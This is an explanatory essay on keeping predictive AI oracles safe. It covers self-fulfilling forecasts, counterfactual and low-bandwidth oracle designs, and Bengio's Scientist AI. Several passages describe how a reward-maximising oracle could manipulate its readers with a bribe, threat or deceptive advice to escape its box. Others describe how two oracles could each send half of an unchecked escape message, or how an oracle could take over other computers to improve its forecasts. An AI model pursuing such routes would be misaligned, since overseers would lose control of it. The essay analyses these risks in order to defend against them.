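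A better scoring rule can solve part of the problem. For yes-or-no questions, owners who know a limit on how strongly announcements affect outcomes can design a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But the reward for accuracy under such a rule varies enormously with the probability being forecast. In one illustration, a human expert might receive millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that also includes audits. That result covers only yes-or-no questions and particular forms of reaction.

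All of this concerns what a scoring rule rewards. An oracle would exploit the reward only if it understood how people would react to its announcements and chose them to raise its score.

### Predictors that are not trying to influence anyone

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (LessWrong, 2019) is about whether a predictor has to be calculating to be dangerous. In the story, a company builds a machine trained only to reduce its prediction errors, and people argue about whether it will still steer the world through self-fulfilling predictions.

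*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes one way an oracle could make self-fulfilling predictions without intending to. The machine might model a world that contains another predictor, which models a world containing another, and so on down to one that has crashed and gives no answer. Each predictor works out how people would react to the answer of the one inside it, so each layer brings the final answer closer to a fixed point, a prediction that comes true when people react to it. This can happen without the machine identifying any of these predictors as itself.

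Ordinary retraining can have the same effect. In the bank example, suppose the oracle announces a 60% chance of a run for many similar banks, then announces the observed frequency of runs for the next group, and so on. After ten rounds it announces 98.6%, or 10.7% if it started at 40%. The procedure doesn't reward the oracle for choosing either future, but the twenty-point difference at the start determines which one occurs. Oesterheld and colleagues consider methods of this kind safer, because they lead to honest forecasts and do not optimise the choice of fixed point for any goal. This is an improvement, but it leaves the outcome to chance or to whoever sets the starting point.

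Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues developed the general theory of the subject in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their framework uses a function that maps each predictor to the data the world would produce if people used that predictor. A predictor is *performatively stable* if no other predictor has lower error on the data that results from its use. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when each predictor is judged on the data that would result from its own use. In the bank example, all three fixed points are stable, but the optimal forecast is the false announcement of 100%. Repeated retraining leads to a stable predictor if predictions affect the data smoothly and weakly enough.

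Perdomo's 2025 paper removes the need for smoothness by converting existing algorithms for forecasting against an adversary into a predictor that remains calibrated however people react, as long as it can choose its announcements partly at random. In the deposit-guarantee case, it could announce 50% six times in ten and 50.01% the other four. If runs followed 80% of the 50% announcements and only 5% of the 50.01% announcements, they would still occur about half the time overall, as forecast.

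The paper gives an example in which such calibration is worth little. An announcement of 50% or less makes the true chance one percentage point higher than announced, and a larger announcement makes it one point lower. A predictor that alternates between 50% and slightly more than 50% passes every test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Yet its penalty is about 0.25, the worst available, while always announcing 0% or always announcing 100% would bring a penalty of only 0.01. The method also learns from many repetitions of the same situation, which an oracle asked about a particular war or bank would not have.

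*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to treating this as a purely technical problem. It argues that every applied prediction system changes what it predicts, and that institutions should keep responding to those changes instead of looking for an equilibrium. For example, it says the Black–Scholes–Merton model of option prices "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved. The objection is fair in that no theorem about fixed points can show that a calm bank is better than a failed one. But an institution would need the mathematics to discover that a second correct forecast existed.

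### How many questions this affects

Many questions resemble the one about the comet more than the one about bank runs. The melting point of an alloy, the cause of a past epidemic and the truth of a theorem do not depend on what anyone announces, even if people use the answers to change other things. But a question can leave this class as human abilities grow. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft altered the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing into it, so a forecast that an asteroid will strike the Earth might now help to prevent the collision.

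A second class consists of questions whose answers only weakly affect the outcome. If raising the announcement by one point always changes the true chance by less than one point, there is only one fixed point, so nobody can choose among futures. The incentive to exaggerate is also limited. Under the quadratic score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that if raising the announcement by ten points moves the true chance by at most a tenth of a point, the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is wrong by at most half a percentage point.

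Election forecasts probably change the results they predict, although the size of the effect is hard to establish. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute whether early leaders usually widen their lead or lose some of it. Owners can reduce the problem by asking less precise questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that giving the answer does not change which answer is best. A forecast might cut a candidate's expected share from 62% to 60%, but the answer to who will win stays the same.

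A prediction can have a large effect on the outcome even when there is only one fixed point, meaning only one prediction that would come true if announced. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine companies whose profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicts. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. The only prediction that comes true is 10.5, 75% more than the company would have earned without one.

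The remaining questions are those whose outcome the answer can decide, such as whether a bank will survive the week, a currency will hold its value or two armies will keep a truce. Armstrong and O'Rourke call these the worst questions to put to an oracle whose answers people read, because it can make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it. They are a small share of all possible questions but probably a much larger share of those governments and investors would pay to have answered.

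A prediction can also begin to affect its own outcome as people come to trust the oracle. Few depositors would empty their accounts on a newspaper columnist's guess, but many would on a warning from a system that had been right about everything for ten years. A perfect record on unrelated questions, such as melting points and eclipses, would therefore give the oracle more influence over bank runs. The most direct remedy is to ask the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, and to reward it only in cases where nobody does.

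## Oracles that gain nothing from the effects of their answers

If an oracle's owners grade it on a published forecast, it can raise its score by changing what readers do. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs that limit this. A *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads its answer. A *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of answers that its owners believe are safe.

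Their paper starts from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle receives a question and chooses one of many possible outputs. Most outputs earn an ordinary reward, but at least one, labelled *e*, would eventually lead its readers to release the oracle, which would then collect the highest possible reward. That output might be a bribe, a threat, or advice with an unforeseen consequence. An oracle that maximises its reward and can find *e* will always choose it, however much its owners reward accuracy.

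Nobody knows whether such a message exists for any particular group of readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it does, both because nobody can say how powerful AI will become or how easily answers can manipulate people, and because a design safe in the worst case should also be safe in milder ones. Their other assumptions are much more optimistic, namely that the oracle has no other way out of its box and that it pursues exactly the reward its designers specified.

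### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Owners could make *e* worthless by switching the oracle off for good before anyone read its answer, but the oracle would then have no reason to answer correctly either. The counterfactual oracle restores that reason with an occasional *erasure*:

1. The owners ask about a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
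2. A random draw decides whether the erasure event *E* occurs.
3. Usually it does not. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do its owners read the answer.
4. If an erasure does occur, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of *F*, and grades it.

The reward is therefore

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Take the quadratic score, −(*F* − *o*)², and suppose that erasures have probability *ε*. Let *m* and *v* be the expected value and variance of *F* given an erasure. The oracle's expected reward is then

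−*ε* [*v* + (*m* − *o*)²]

Nobody reads the answer in an erasure, so the answer cannot change *m* or *v*. The oracle can only reduce the second part, and it does best by answering *m*, the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. The oracle no longer has a reason to send the message *e*, because it gets no reward when people read the message, and *e* is a bad forecast in an erasure.

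*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In "read mode" no arrow leads to the reward, and in "reward mode" no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world at the same time.

The draw must be unrelated to the question. If owners erased answers only on quiet days, the oracle would learn to forecast what happens on quiet days. The draw must also be beyond the oracle's influence. Under the quadratic score, a graded answer never earns more than zero, so an oracle that could affect the draw would do best to prevent all erasures.

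Owners can also ask what would happen if they took some action *X*. In his slides *AI safety*, Armstrong multiplies the reward by a further term that is 1 if *X* happens and 0 otherwise. The best answer is then the expected value of *F* given an erasure and *X*. Governments tend to guarantee bank deposits when a run already looks likely, so a forecast of what follows a guarantee could make guarantees look worse than they are. Owners can avoid this by choosing the action at random whenever an erasure occurs, but few governments would set banking policy at random.

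### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a prediction, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so these silent profits run from 25 down to 0. If the prediction is public, the profit is 70% of the silent profit plus 60% of the prediction, as in the rule described earlier. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's identity as input, predicted its profit, and learned only from erasures.

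The network's error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on published answers did not. Company 20's profit, for example, rises from 6 to 7.8 when the oracle predicts 6, so a fully trained oracle's published forecast for it is 1.8 too low. The table compares such forecasts with the self-confirming ones, which would have come true.

| Silent profit | Published prediction | Actual profit | Error | Self-confirming prediction |
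|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 15.6 | 3.6 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 43.75 |

The rules of the experiment determine how large the lasting error is. A fully trained oracle misses by 30% of the silent profit, so its squared error is 0.09 times the square of that profit. Silent profits are whole numbers from 0 to 25, and their squares average 212.5, so the mean squared error is about 19. The typical miss is therefore about 4.4, compared with an average silent profit of 12.5.

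More training would not reduce this error, because the oracle already answers its question perfectly. The owners could remove the error only by grading published answers, which would again let the oracle gain from its readers' reactions. That would do little harm with these companies, since each has only one self-confirming prediction. But if a bank might survive or fail depending on the forecast, the oracle would have a reason to prefer one outcome.

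The experiment illustrates the design's drawbacks better than its safety. A network with 128 hidden units could not have written a persuasive message, so its good behaviour is no evidence of how a system capable of persuasion would behave.

### Whether the answer is about the right world

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it may be accurate but of little use to someone who has read it. Heitzig (2026) raises this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, arguing that people consult an oracle to act on its answers, so whenever the outcome depends on what they believe, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world".

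The objection holds for the bank with three correct forecasts. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% if nobody publishes anything. The counterfactual oracle answers 20%, and under the earlier formula, publishing that figure lowers the true chance to about 16%. This oracle has not chosen the bank's future, so it is much better than one that announces 99%. But the finance minister does not learn from its answer that a 99% forecast would also have come true.

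Heitzig instead proposes that the oracle report a range rather than a single number. Readers might act on any part of the range, so the answer is the smallest set of values that contains every outcome such readings could produce and no others. A fixed mathematical rule determines this set, so the oracle has no choice to make. If higher forecasts never lower the outcome, and announcing a range never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause, the answer is an interval. It runs from what would happen if the oracle said nothing to the self-confirming value reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast.

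For company 20 that interval is 6 to 10.5. For the bank it is 10% to 20%, which still leaves out the 99% forecast. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that a reader who starts from the silent value would never reach 99%, but also offers a wider interval that includes every self-confirming value. For the bank, the wider interval would run from 10% to 99%, which is not very helpful.

A range works better than a counterfactual answer for questions whose answers depend on how readers react. But to give a range, the oracle must estimate how people would react to every answer it might give, while the owners see only how people react to the answer it gave. Heitzig leaves this as an open problem. A counterfactual oracle avoids it because the owners grade its forecasts in the same situation the forecasts describe.

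### Choosing from a short list

The owners of a low-bandwidth oracle instead leave the message *e* off the list of permitted answers. They read every answer and reward the oracle for the outcome, so it can still gain from the effects of its answers on them. One way to draw up the list is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

For example, the owners might ask the oracle to choose from a list of the companies on a stock exchange and reward it according to how well the chosen company performs over the next week. With *n* companies on the list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a reward of (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), where *r* is the chosen company's rank, so the oracle gets 1 for choosing the best performer and 0 for choosing the worst.

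Each reward must depend on one answer only. An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together let it escape. The owners therefore have to settle the reward for one question before they ask the next.

Since people read the answers, the design works best for questions that are "top answer preserving", as defined earlier. Suppose the owners of the 26 companies ask which one will make the largest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 3%. If the oracle said nothing, the leader would make 25 and the runner-up 24. Naming the runner-up would raise its profit to only 24.7, so the leader is the only correct answer. If being named adds 30%, a company that would have made 20 reaches 26 and overtakes the leader. Any of six answers would then come true if given, and the oracle could choose among them for reasons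 of its own.

Some useful questions have no answer that a machine can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine owners who want to know which of many research projects to fund. The owners could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They can compare the two entirely by their own judgement, which makes the method very flexible. But the oracle then does best by picking the project that will most impress them, which may not be the one that achieves the most.

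### Why two short answers are less safe than one

Suppose the owners are confident that no five-bit message is dangerous. Five bits can distinguish only 2⁵ = 32 answers, but the owners want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and another for the last five.

The owners judged 32 short messages, each on its own. The two oracles together can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, and the owners checked none of them. If one of these is a ten-bit version of *e*, each oracle can contribute half, and both collect the highest reward when the owners read the combined message. Keeping the oracles apart might not prevent this, since each could work out what the other would do.

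Splitting an answer between two oracles is safe if the owners can verify the first half before they ask for the second. They then reward the first oracle and shut it down before the second oracle answers, so the first has nothing to gain from what the second adds. This works for a password that can be checked one character at a time, but owners can rarely test half of a reactor design.

A contestant using the name sandfort suggested combining the two designs, so that the owners grade a short answer only after an erasure. They could then run many oracles in sequence without stopping to determine each reward, and end the series at the first erasure. If 1% of answers are erased, a series of 20 has an 82% chance of finishing without an erasure. The owners could build a long answer from short ones this way, but they would be relying on the counterfactual reward for safety, because the combined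 message could be any length.

### What it costs to grade an unread answer

An automatic system can look up a share price in three months' time, but it can find out whether a medical treatment works only if somebody gives the treatment to patients. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this limit. A question about a treatment is useful only if the owners test the treatment after an erasure.

Medicine already has a similar practice. A hospital may use a statistical model to predict which patients will fall seriously ill, and doctors then treat those patients so fewer of them do. A model retrained on the results will wrongly learn that these patients were never at much risk. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes withholding the model's score for some patients and retraining the model only on their results. This group must be large enough to keep the model accurate, but a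 larger group deprives more people of a useful warning. The paper says this looks "ethically tenuous", but that the alternatives make the scores less accurate for everyone.

An oracle's owners would face a similar loss whenever an erasure fell on an important question. A cabinet that lost its forecast of an invasion would have to decide without it, and would be under great pressure to recover it. Yet if the oracle expected its owners to break the rule when the stakes were high, "given an erasure" would no longer mean "given that nobody reads it", and the oracle would again have an incentive to influence them when answering those questions. The design therefore depends on the owners' discipline as well as on the formula.

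Rare erasures also make learning slow. A government that asked one question a day and erased 1% of the answers would grade three or four a year. The online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* raises this difficulty, and one participant suggests training the oracle on other data first and using erasures only to keep it up to date. Another warns that recording zero reward for every answer people read could mislead the learning process, and suggests not updating the system in those cases.

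*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasure into the oracle's own model. The oracle always shows its answer, but it calculates that answer for an imagined world in which people see a blank screen. The cabinet would then always get its forecast. But real people never see a blank screen, so the oracle has no examples to learn from. Holtman suggests using records of times when people were reading the answer to an unrelated question, which would give them just as little information about the present one.

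*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) avoids erasures by making several predictors compete. An example from earlier work shows the problem with using only one. An owner must choose between a plan with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. The second plan's outcome is easier to predict, so under a common scoring rule a single predictor expects a score of −0.69 if it is honest and −0.56 if it understates the first plan's chance of success and the owner picks the second. Hudson subtracts from each predictor's score the average score of its rivals. Choosing the more predictable plan raises all the predictors' original scores together, so the subtraction cancels the gain.

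Hudson proves that with two or more predictors that know the true chances, the owner always ends up with the preferred plan when no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecast. In small experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive alone. It is probably the most practical of these alternatives for ordinary decisions, because the owners can read every forecast. It would not protect against the message *e*, though, because subtracting one score from another doesn't help if both predictors would rather be free than win.

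### Other people's oracles

When an erasure prevents owners from reading an oracle's answer, they will be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle would anticipate it, and its best answer would then be a forecast of a world in which people read the second oracle's reply. If that reply could start a bank run, the first oracle would have to predict the run.

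The same problem arises when the oracles belong to different people. Suppose two rival investment firms each own a counterfactual oracle, and each firm independently erases 1% of its oracle's answers. In 99% of the cases where one firm erases a forecast, the other is reading its own and trading on it. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* pointed out that the oracles could then learn from one another's effects and make manipulative predictions, even though each owner had followed the rules. The owners can prevent this by using the same random draw, so that all the answers are erased together. One owner with several oracles could easily arrange this, but rival firms or governments would have to tell one another which questions they were asking.

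In a 2019 LessWrong post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. Many of the best entries used a counterfactual oracle to speed up human work. For example, owners might ask which research articles a forum's members would rate most highly next year if the oracle said nothing, then read the predicted articles at once. Another contestant proposed asking for the most useful message the owners would want to send themselves from a week in the future.

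The contestant cousin_it noticed that such a forecast is only as safe as the world it describes. If a hostile AI would seize control during that week, an accurate prediction of the message would reproduce what the hostile AI wrote. If different oracles predict overlapping periods, one forecast could include another, and a message could pass back from decades ahead. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* awarded $150 for this "bucket chain" flaw. One remedy from the discussion is to stop using oracles for *N* days whenever an oracle that looks *N* days ahead has an erasure. That breaks the chain but still allows a message to travel back one step. This can happen even if the oracle has no wish to influence anyone, so no change to its reward would prevent it.

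### Whether the trained system wants the reward

The argument for the counterfactual oracle shows which answer earns the most reward, but the design protects the owners only if the trained system pursues that reward and nothing else. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) finds that the counterfactual design removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. It also calls reward "a kind of fiction" after training, when the system receives no rewards but keeps behaving as if it did. The analysis assumes that the reward from training still predicts what the system will do.

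That assumption could fail without anyone noticing. One trained oracle might try to match the true outcome, while another might try to make the grading system record a perfect match by any means it could find. As long as neither can interfere with the grader, both give the same answers and receive the same grades. A third might care about future questions and use today's answer to make them easier. Ordinary training works against the third kind because it adjusts the system to reduce its error on the current question, which penalises giving up accuracy now for later gain. Methods that keep the systems with the best record over many questions would favour the third kind.

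Random erasures offer some protection here. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a closely related method in which developers keep training a system on a random sample of the cases it meets in use. If the system cannot tell in advance which cases they will grade, it cannot behave well only on those. Like checking answers at random, this is a strong safeguard against frequent misbehaviour but a weak one against a single dangerous answer, which would probably reach its readers before any grade could discourage it.

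The reward also covers only what the oracle writes. SilentCal (2018), in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, notes that this reward does not limit how the oracle arrives at an answer, so an oracle that could reach other computers might take them over to improve its forecast. SilentCal suggests an oracle that is certain its actions have no effects and so sees no reason to try to influence anything. One commenter, Matthew Barnett, thought it risky to build in a false belief, because the belief could make the oracle more harmful if it got out of its box. SilentCal worried more that the oracle might correct the belief.

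These proposals all try to give a very capable system the right incentives. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead hope to train a predictor that never develops a stake in the effects of its answers.

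## Bengio's Scientist AI, a predictor trained without regard to consequences

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, calls this predictor Scientist AI. He and twelve co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Later that year he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, to build it.

Most earlier plans for a safe oracle start with a superintelligence that may already have its own preferences, and limit what it can do or what it gains by acting. Bengio and colleagues aim to prevent those preferences from forming. They call the resulting predictor "disinterested", meaning that it can foresee the effects of its answers but its training gives it no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

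Ordinary training gives chatbots goals, Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Chatbots first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. Developers then reward them for results and for approval, which can add further goals that nobody chose. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier work on oracles had assumed they too would need rewards for good predictions. Such rewards could even favour a world with fewer people to predict. Scientist AI's developers would train it only to explain a fixed collection of past data and, unlike the owners of a counterfactual oracle, would not grade anything it says after release.

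### From text to probabilities

Scientist AI would be trained on the text that companies already use for chatbots, but software would first rewrite every record as a true statement. It would turn direct measurements, proved theorems and program outputs into statements of fact, and nearly everything else into *communication acts*, records that a particular source made a claim. For example, one record would truthfully state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s², even though the claim is false.

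The predictor then has to explain why the society wrote this. Perhaps the Earth is flat, or perhaps the members share a mistaken belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two shapes start out equally likely, and that such a website has a 90% chance of existing if the Earth is flat and a 60% chance if it is round. The website then raises the probability of a flat Earth from 50% to 60%. Satellite measurements that are a million times likelier on a round Earth lower it to about 1.5 in a million. A thousand more websites would hardly change that, because people copying one another would explain them all.

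This kind of reweighting produces a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement deserves given the data and a starting assumption. In symbols, the target is

*P*_n(*y* | *x*) = *P*_0(*y* | *x*, *D*_n)

where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, *D*_n is the collection of *n* records, and *P*_0 is the prior, a set of starting weights over possible causal accounts of the world. The prior should be broad and might, for instance, favour accounts with short descriptions. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for questions in ordinary language, so developers would train a neural network, the predictor *Q*(*y* | *x*), to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because no aim comes between its estimate and its answer. An honest predictor in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor.

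A second trained component, the *explainer*, proposes hypotheses that might be relevant to a question. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the explainer might propose a proof sketch. The predictor gives each step a probability, and the system averages over several such sketches. When the data contain a claim, the explainer must include the hypothesis that the claim is true. If the data contain the claim that the Earth is flat, for example, the predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, as well as how likely people are to make it.

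Verified facts are scarce in subjects such as politics. The predictor uses them mainly to learn what a factual statement looks like, so that its owners can later ask whether a minister will resign rather than what commentators would write about it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method needs some verified facts, but that a small percentage of errors among them should make little difference.

### The guardrail

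Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, decides whether to release each answer. It asks the same predictor how likely some harmful event *H* is if the answer goes out, and how likely *H* is if the system stays silent. The scaffold withholds the answer if

logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | silence) ≥ *α*

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *α* is a threshold that people choose. Doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to the logit. A guardrail with *α* = 0.69 would therefore block an answer that raised the risk of an epidemic from 0.1% to just over 0.2%, or from 10% to just over 18%. The comparison works only if silence is the cautious choice, which it would not be if a doctor asked how to treat a poisoned child. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

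The scaffold also handles predictions that affect their own outcomes. In the earlier example of a bank with three correct forecasts, it would query the predictor for the chance of a run if the system announced 10%, 50%, 99% and other values. Each query has a single answer because it specifies the announcement. The scaffold would then find the three forecasts that would be correct if announced and select one by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, so whoever writes the criteria decides how the forecast is chosen.

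### What consequence invariance means

The central rule is that training must not reward or penalise a predictor for the actual or predicted consequences of its released answers. This applies to the score, the method of updating the network and the choice of which version to keep. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and developers may add observed effects to the data for a later training run, but they may not keep one version because its answers turned out better in use. Commercial owners would find this hard to obey, since replacing a predictor that customers disliked with one they liked means selecting by consequences.

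Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition, based on symmetry. Let *σ* be a reversible reshuffling of all possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. A simple case swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. Write *σQ* for the predictor that answers each question as *Q* would answer its reshuffled version. Consequence invariance then means the following, for every such *σ*:

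- A predictor is invariant if *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*σy* | *σx*) for every question whose reshuffled version it can also answer.
- A training score *J* is invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(*σQ*).
- A training process is invariant if a step from *σQ*_(t−1) to *σQ*_t is exactly as likely as a step from *Q*_(t−1) to *Q*_t.

The paper's main example is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of moving up between 25% and 75%, people's reactions make that the actual chance. The predictor could therefore drive the number to +10 by announcing 75% whenever it was lower and 25% whenever it was higher. All its forecasts would be accurate, so no check of accuracy would detect the manipulation.

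Invariance rules it out. Swapping up and down throughout the future is a permitted reshuffling here, so the forecast at any value must mirror the forecast at its negative:

*Q*(up | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(up | −*z*)

When the number is at zero, the only forecast that satisfies this condition is 50%. A predictor driving the number to +10 would have to forecast more than 50%, so the condition rules it out. The condition still allows a predictor that pulls the number back to zero from both sides, because that behaviour is symmetric. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world has and whether ordinary language can describe them. Bengio and colleagues call this a "critical caveat" and do not analyse it.

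The paper proves that the ideal posterior is invariant under *σ*. The proof is short because *σ* changes neither the prior nor the data. A half-trained network is almost certainly not invariant, since its errors will be lopsided, so the paper requires invariance only of the training score and process. It is still an open question how closely the formal definition matches the informal rule about rewards.

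### The safety theorem

Even if the training target is ideal, training could stop at a dangerous predictor before reaching it. The theorem limits the probability of this. A predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen amount, *A*_safe, compared with a system that never answered. That comparison uses probabilities from the posterior *P*_n, not the unknown truth about the world.

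The proof is short:

1. Group all possible predictors into bands with nearly the same training score.
2. Let *R*_shell be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
3. Suppose training never multiplies the dangerous share within a band by more than *C*_bad.
4. At every step *t* of training, the dangerous share of each band is then at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, and so is the average over all bands.

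If *ν*_t is the probability distribution of predictors after *t* steps, the result is

*ν*_t(dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the theorem would give no useful bound. *C*_bad limits only how much training favours dangerous predictors over harmless ones that score equally well, so training can still move a network from a band of poor predictors to a band of good ones.

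The hard part is showing that the two numbers are small. The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 healthy users over 100 critical exchanges each. For this harm to occur, the guardrail would have to pass all 10,000 exchanges as safe. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, makes the same point with the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200.

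These figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, which the theorem does not make. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so one bad generalisation, such as treating any calm conversation as safe, could produce all 10,000 errors together. The probability of such a generalisation might be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. The paper does require training to give real weight to safety questions, which would penalise such a mistake wherever the data could reveal it.

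An appendix to the paper puts the argument more generally. It bounds the dangerous share of a band by an expression of the form

e^(*K* − *d*Ψ)

*d* is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how much rarer each one makes dangerous patterns. *K* covers everything that could make those patterns more common, including a lopsided starting distribution, several routes to the same harm, and accidental features of training that favour them. Since *d* is extremely large, the share is tiny if *K* depends only on the size of the harmful plan. But the appendix assumes that Ψ is positive, and notes that the patterns could stop being rare if dangerous errors happened to have little effect on the training score.

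The case for a small *C*_bad relies on consequence invariance. If nothing in training rewards harm, training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by coincidence. This is a good reason to expect that training won't systematically favor them, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much training could favor them by coincidence. Measuring *R*_shell is no easier. Almost no network with random weights would be an accurate predictor, so sampling such networks wouldn't show how many accurate predictors are dangerous.

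### What is proved and what is assumed

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The dangerous share is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell | Proved, given a finite *C*_bad |
| Some causal account that people could write down is correct | Assumed, with an argument from the breadth of language |
| The data are informative, and nobody chose them to steer the result | Assumed |
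| The trained network approaches the posterior as computing power grows | Assumed |
| Factual questions keep their meaning where verified facts are scarce | Argued, untested |
| Developers can make a practical training process invariant | Argued, untested |
| *R*_shell is small | Argued, not established for any particular harm |
| *C*_bad is small | Argued, untested |
| The ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use | Assumed, to be checked case by case |

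The last assumption is easy to overlook. The guardrail judges one answer at a time, and many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable result. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold even though no single answer would reach a threshold of 0.02. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

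They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C*_bad is small. If the predictor approaches the posterior as computing power grows, and the posterior is safe with its guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit of unlimited computing power. No real owner will reach that limit, and the result does not establish how close to the posterior the predictor must be for the system to be safe.

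### Objections to the design

One worry is that a predictor would seek resources or influence in order to be more accurate. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards accuracy gained by changing the world. A network that manipulated people would score no better on a fixed set of past records. A network might still acquire a goal by accident, and for that case they argue that dangerous predictors are rare.

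Another objection is that sorting text into facts and claims means taking sides on disputed questions, including moral ones. The reply is that "this person said torture is wrong" is true or false regardless of one's views on ethics. The predictor can learn from the record without anyone deciding whether torture is wrong, and the paper does not guarantee that it will converge on moral truth.

Hidden knowledge is harder to deal with. A system may contain information that its answers do not reflect, and nobody can train it to report that information without already knowing what it is. Researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Scientist AI's hypotheses are sentences in ordinary language, so owners can ask about them directly, and a made-up justification should conflict with the probabilities the predictor gives to related statements. Knowledge that never takes the form of a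 sentence could stay hidden, and Bengio and his coauthors accept that they have only partly solved the problem.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety. With enough data and computing power, the predictor might answer "unknown" to a question it could have worked out, but it would not be confidently wrong. A guardrail can treat "unknown" as unsafe. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said the hypotheses might drift from the ordinary meaning of their words. He had arguments against this but could not completely rule it out. Drift would do the most damage in politics and psychology, where few verified facts exist to correct it and owners would most want answers.

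### Cost, competition and timing

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is fair for the predictor, since the same training target is meant to secure both, but less convincing for the whole system. Every answer the guardrail withholds makes the oracle less useful, and a rival without a guardrail would give that answer.

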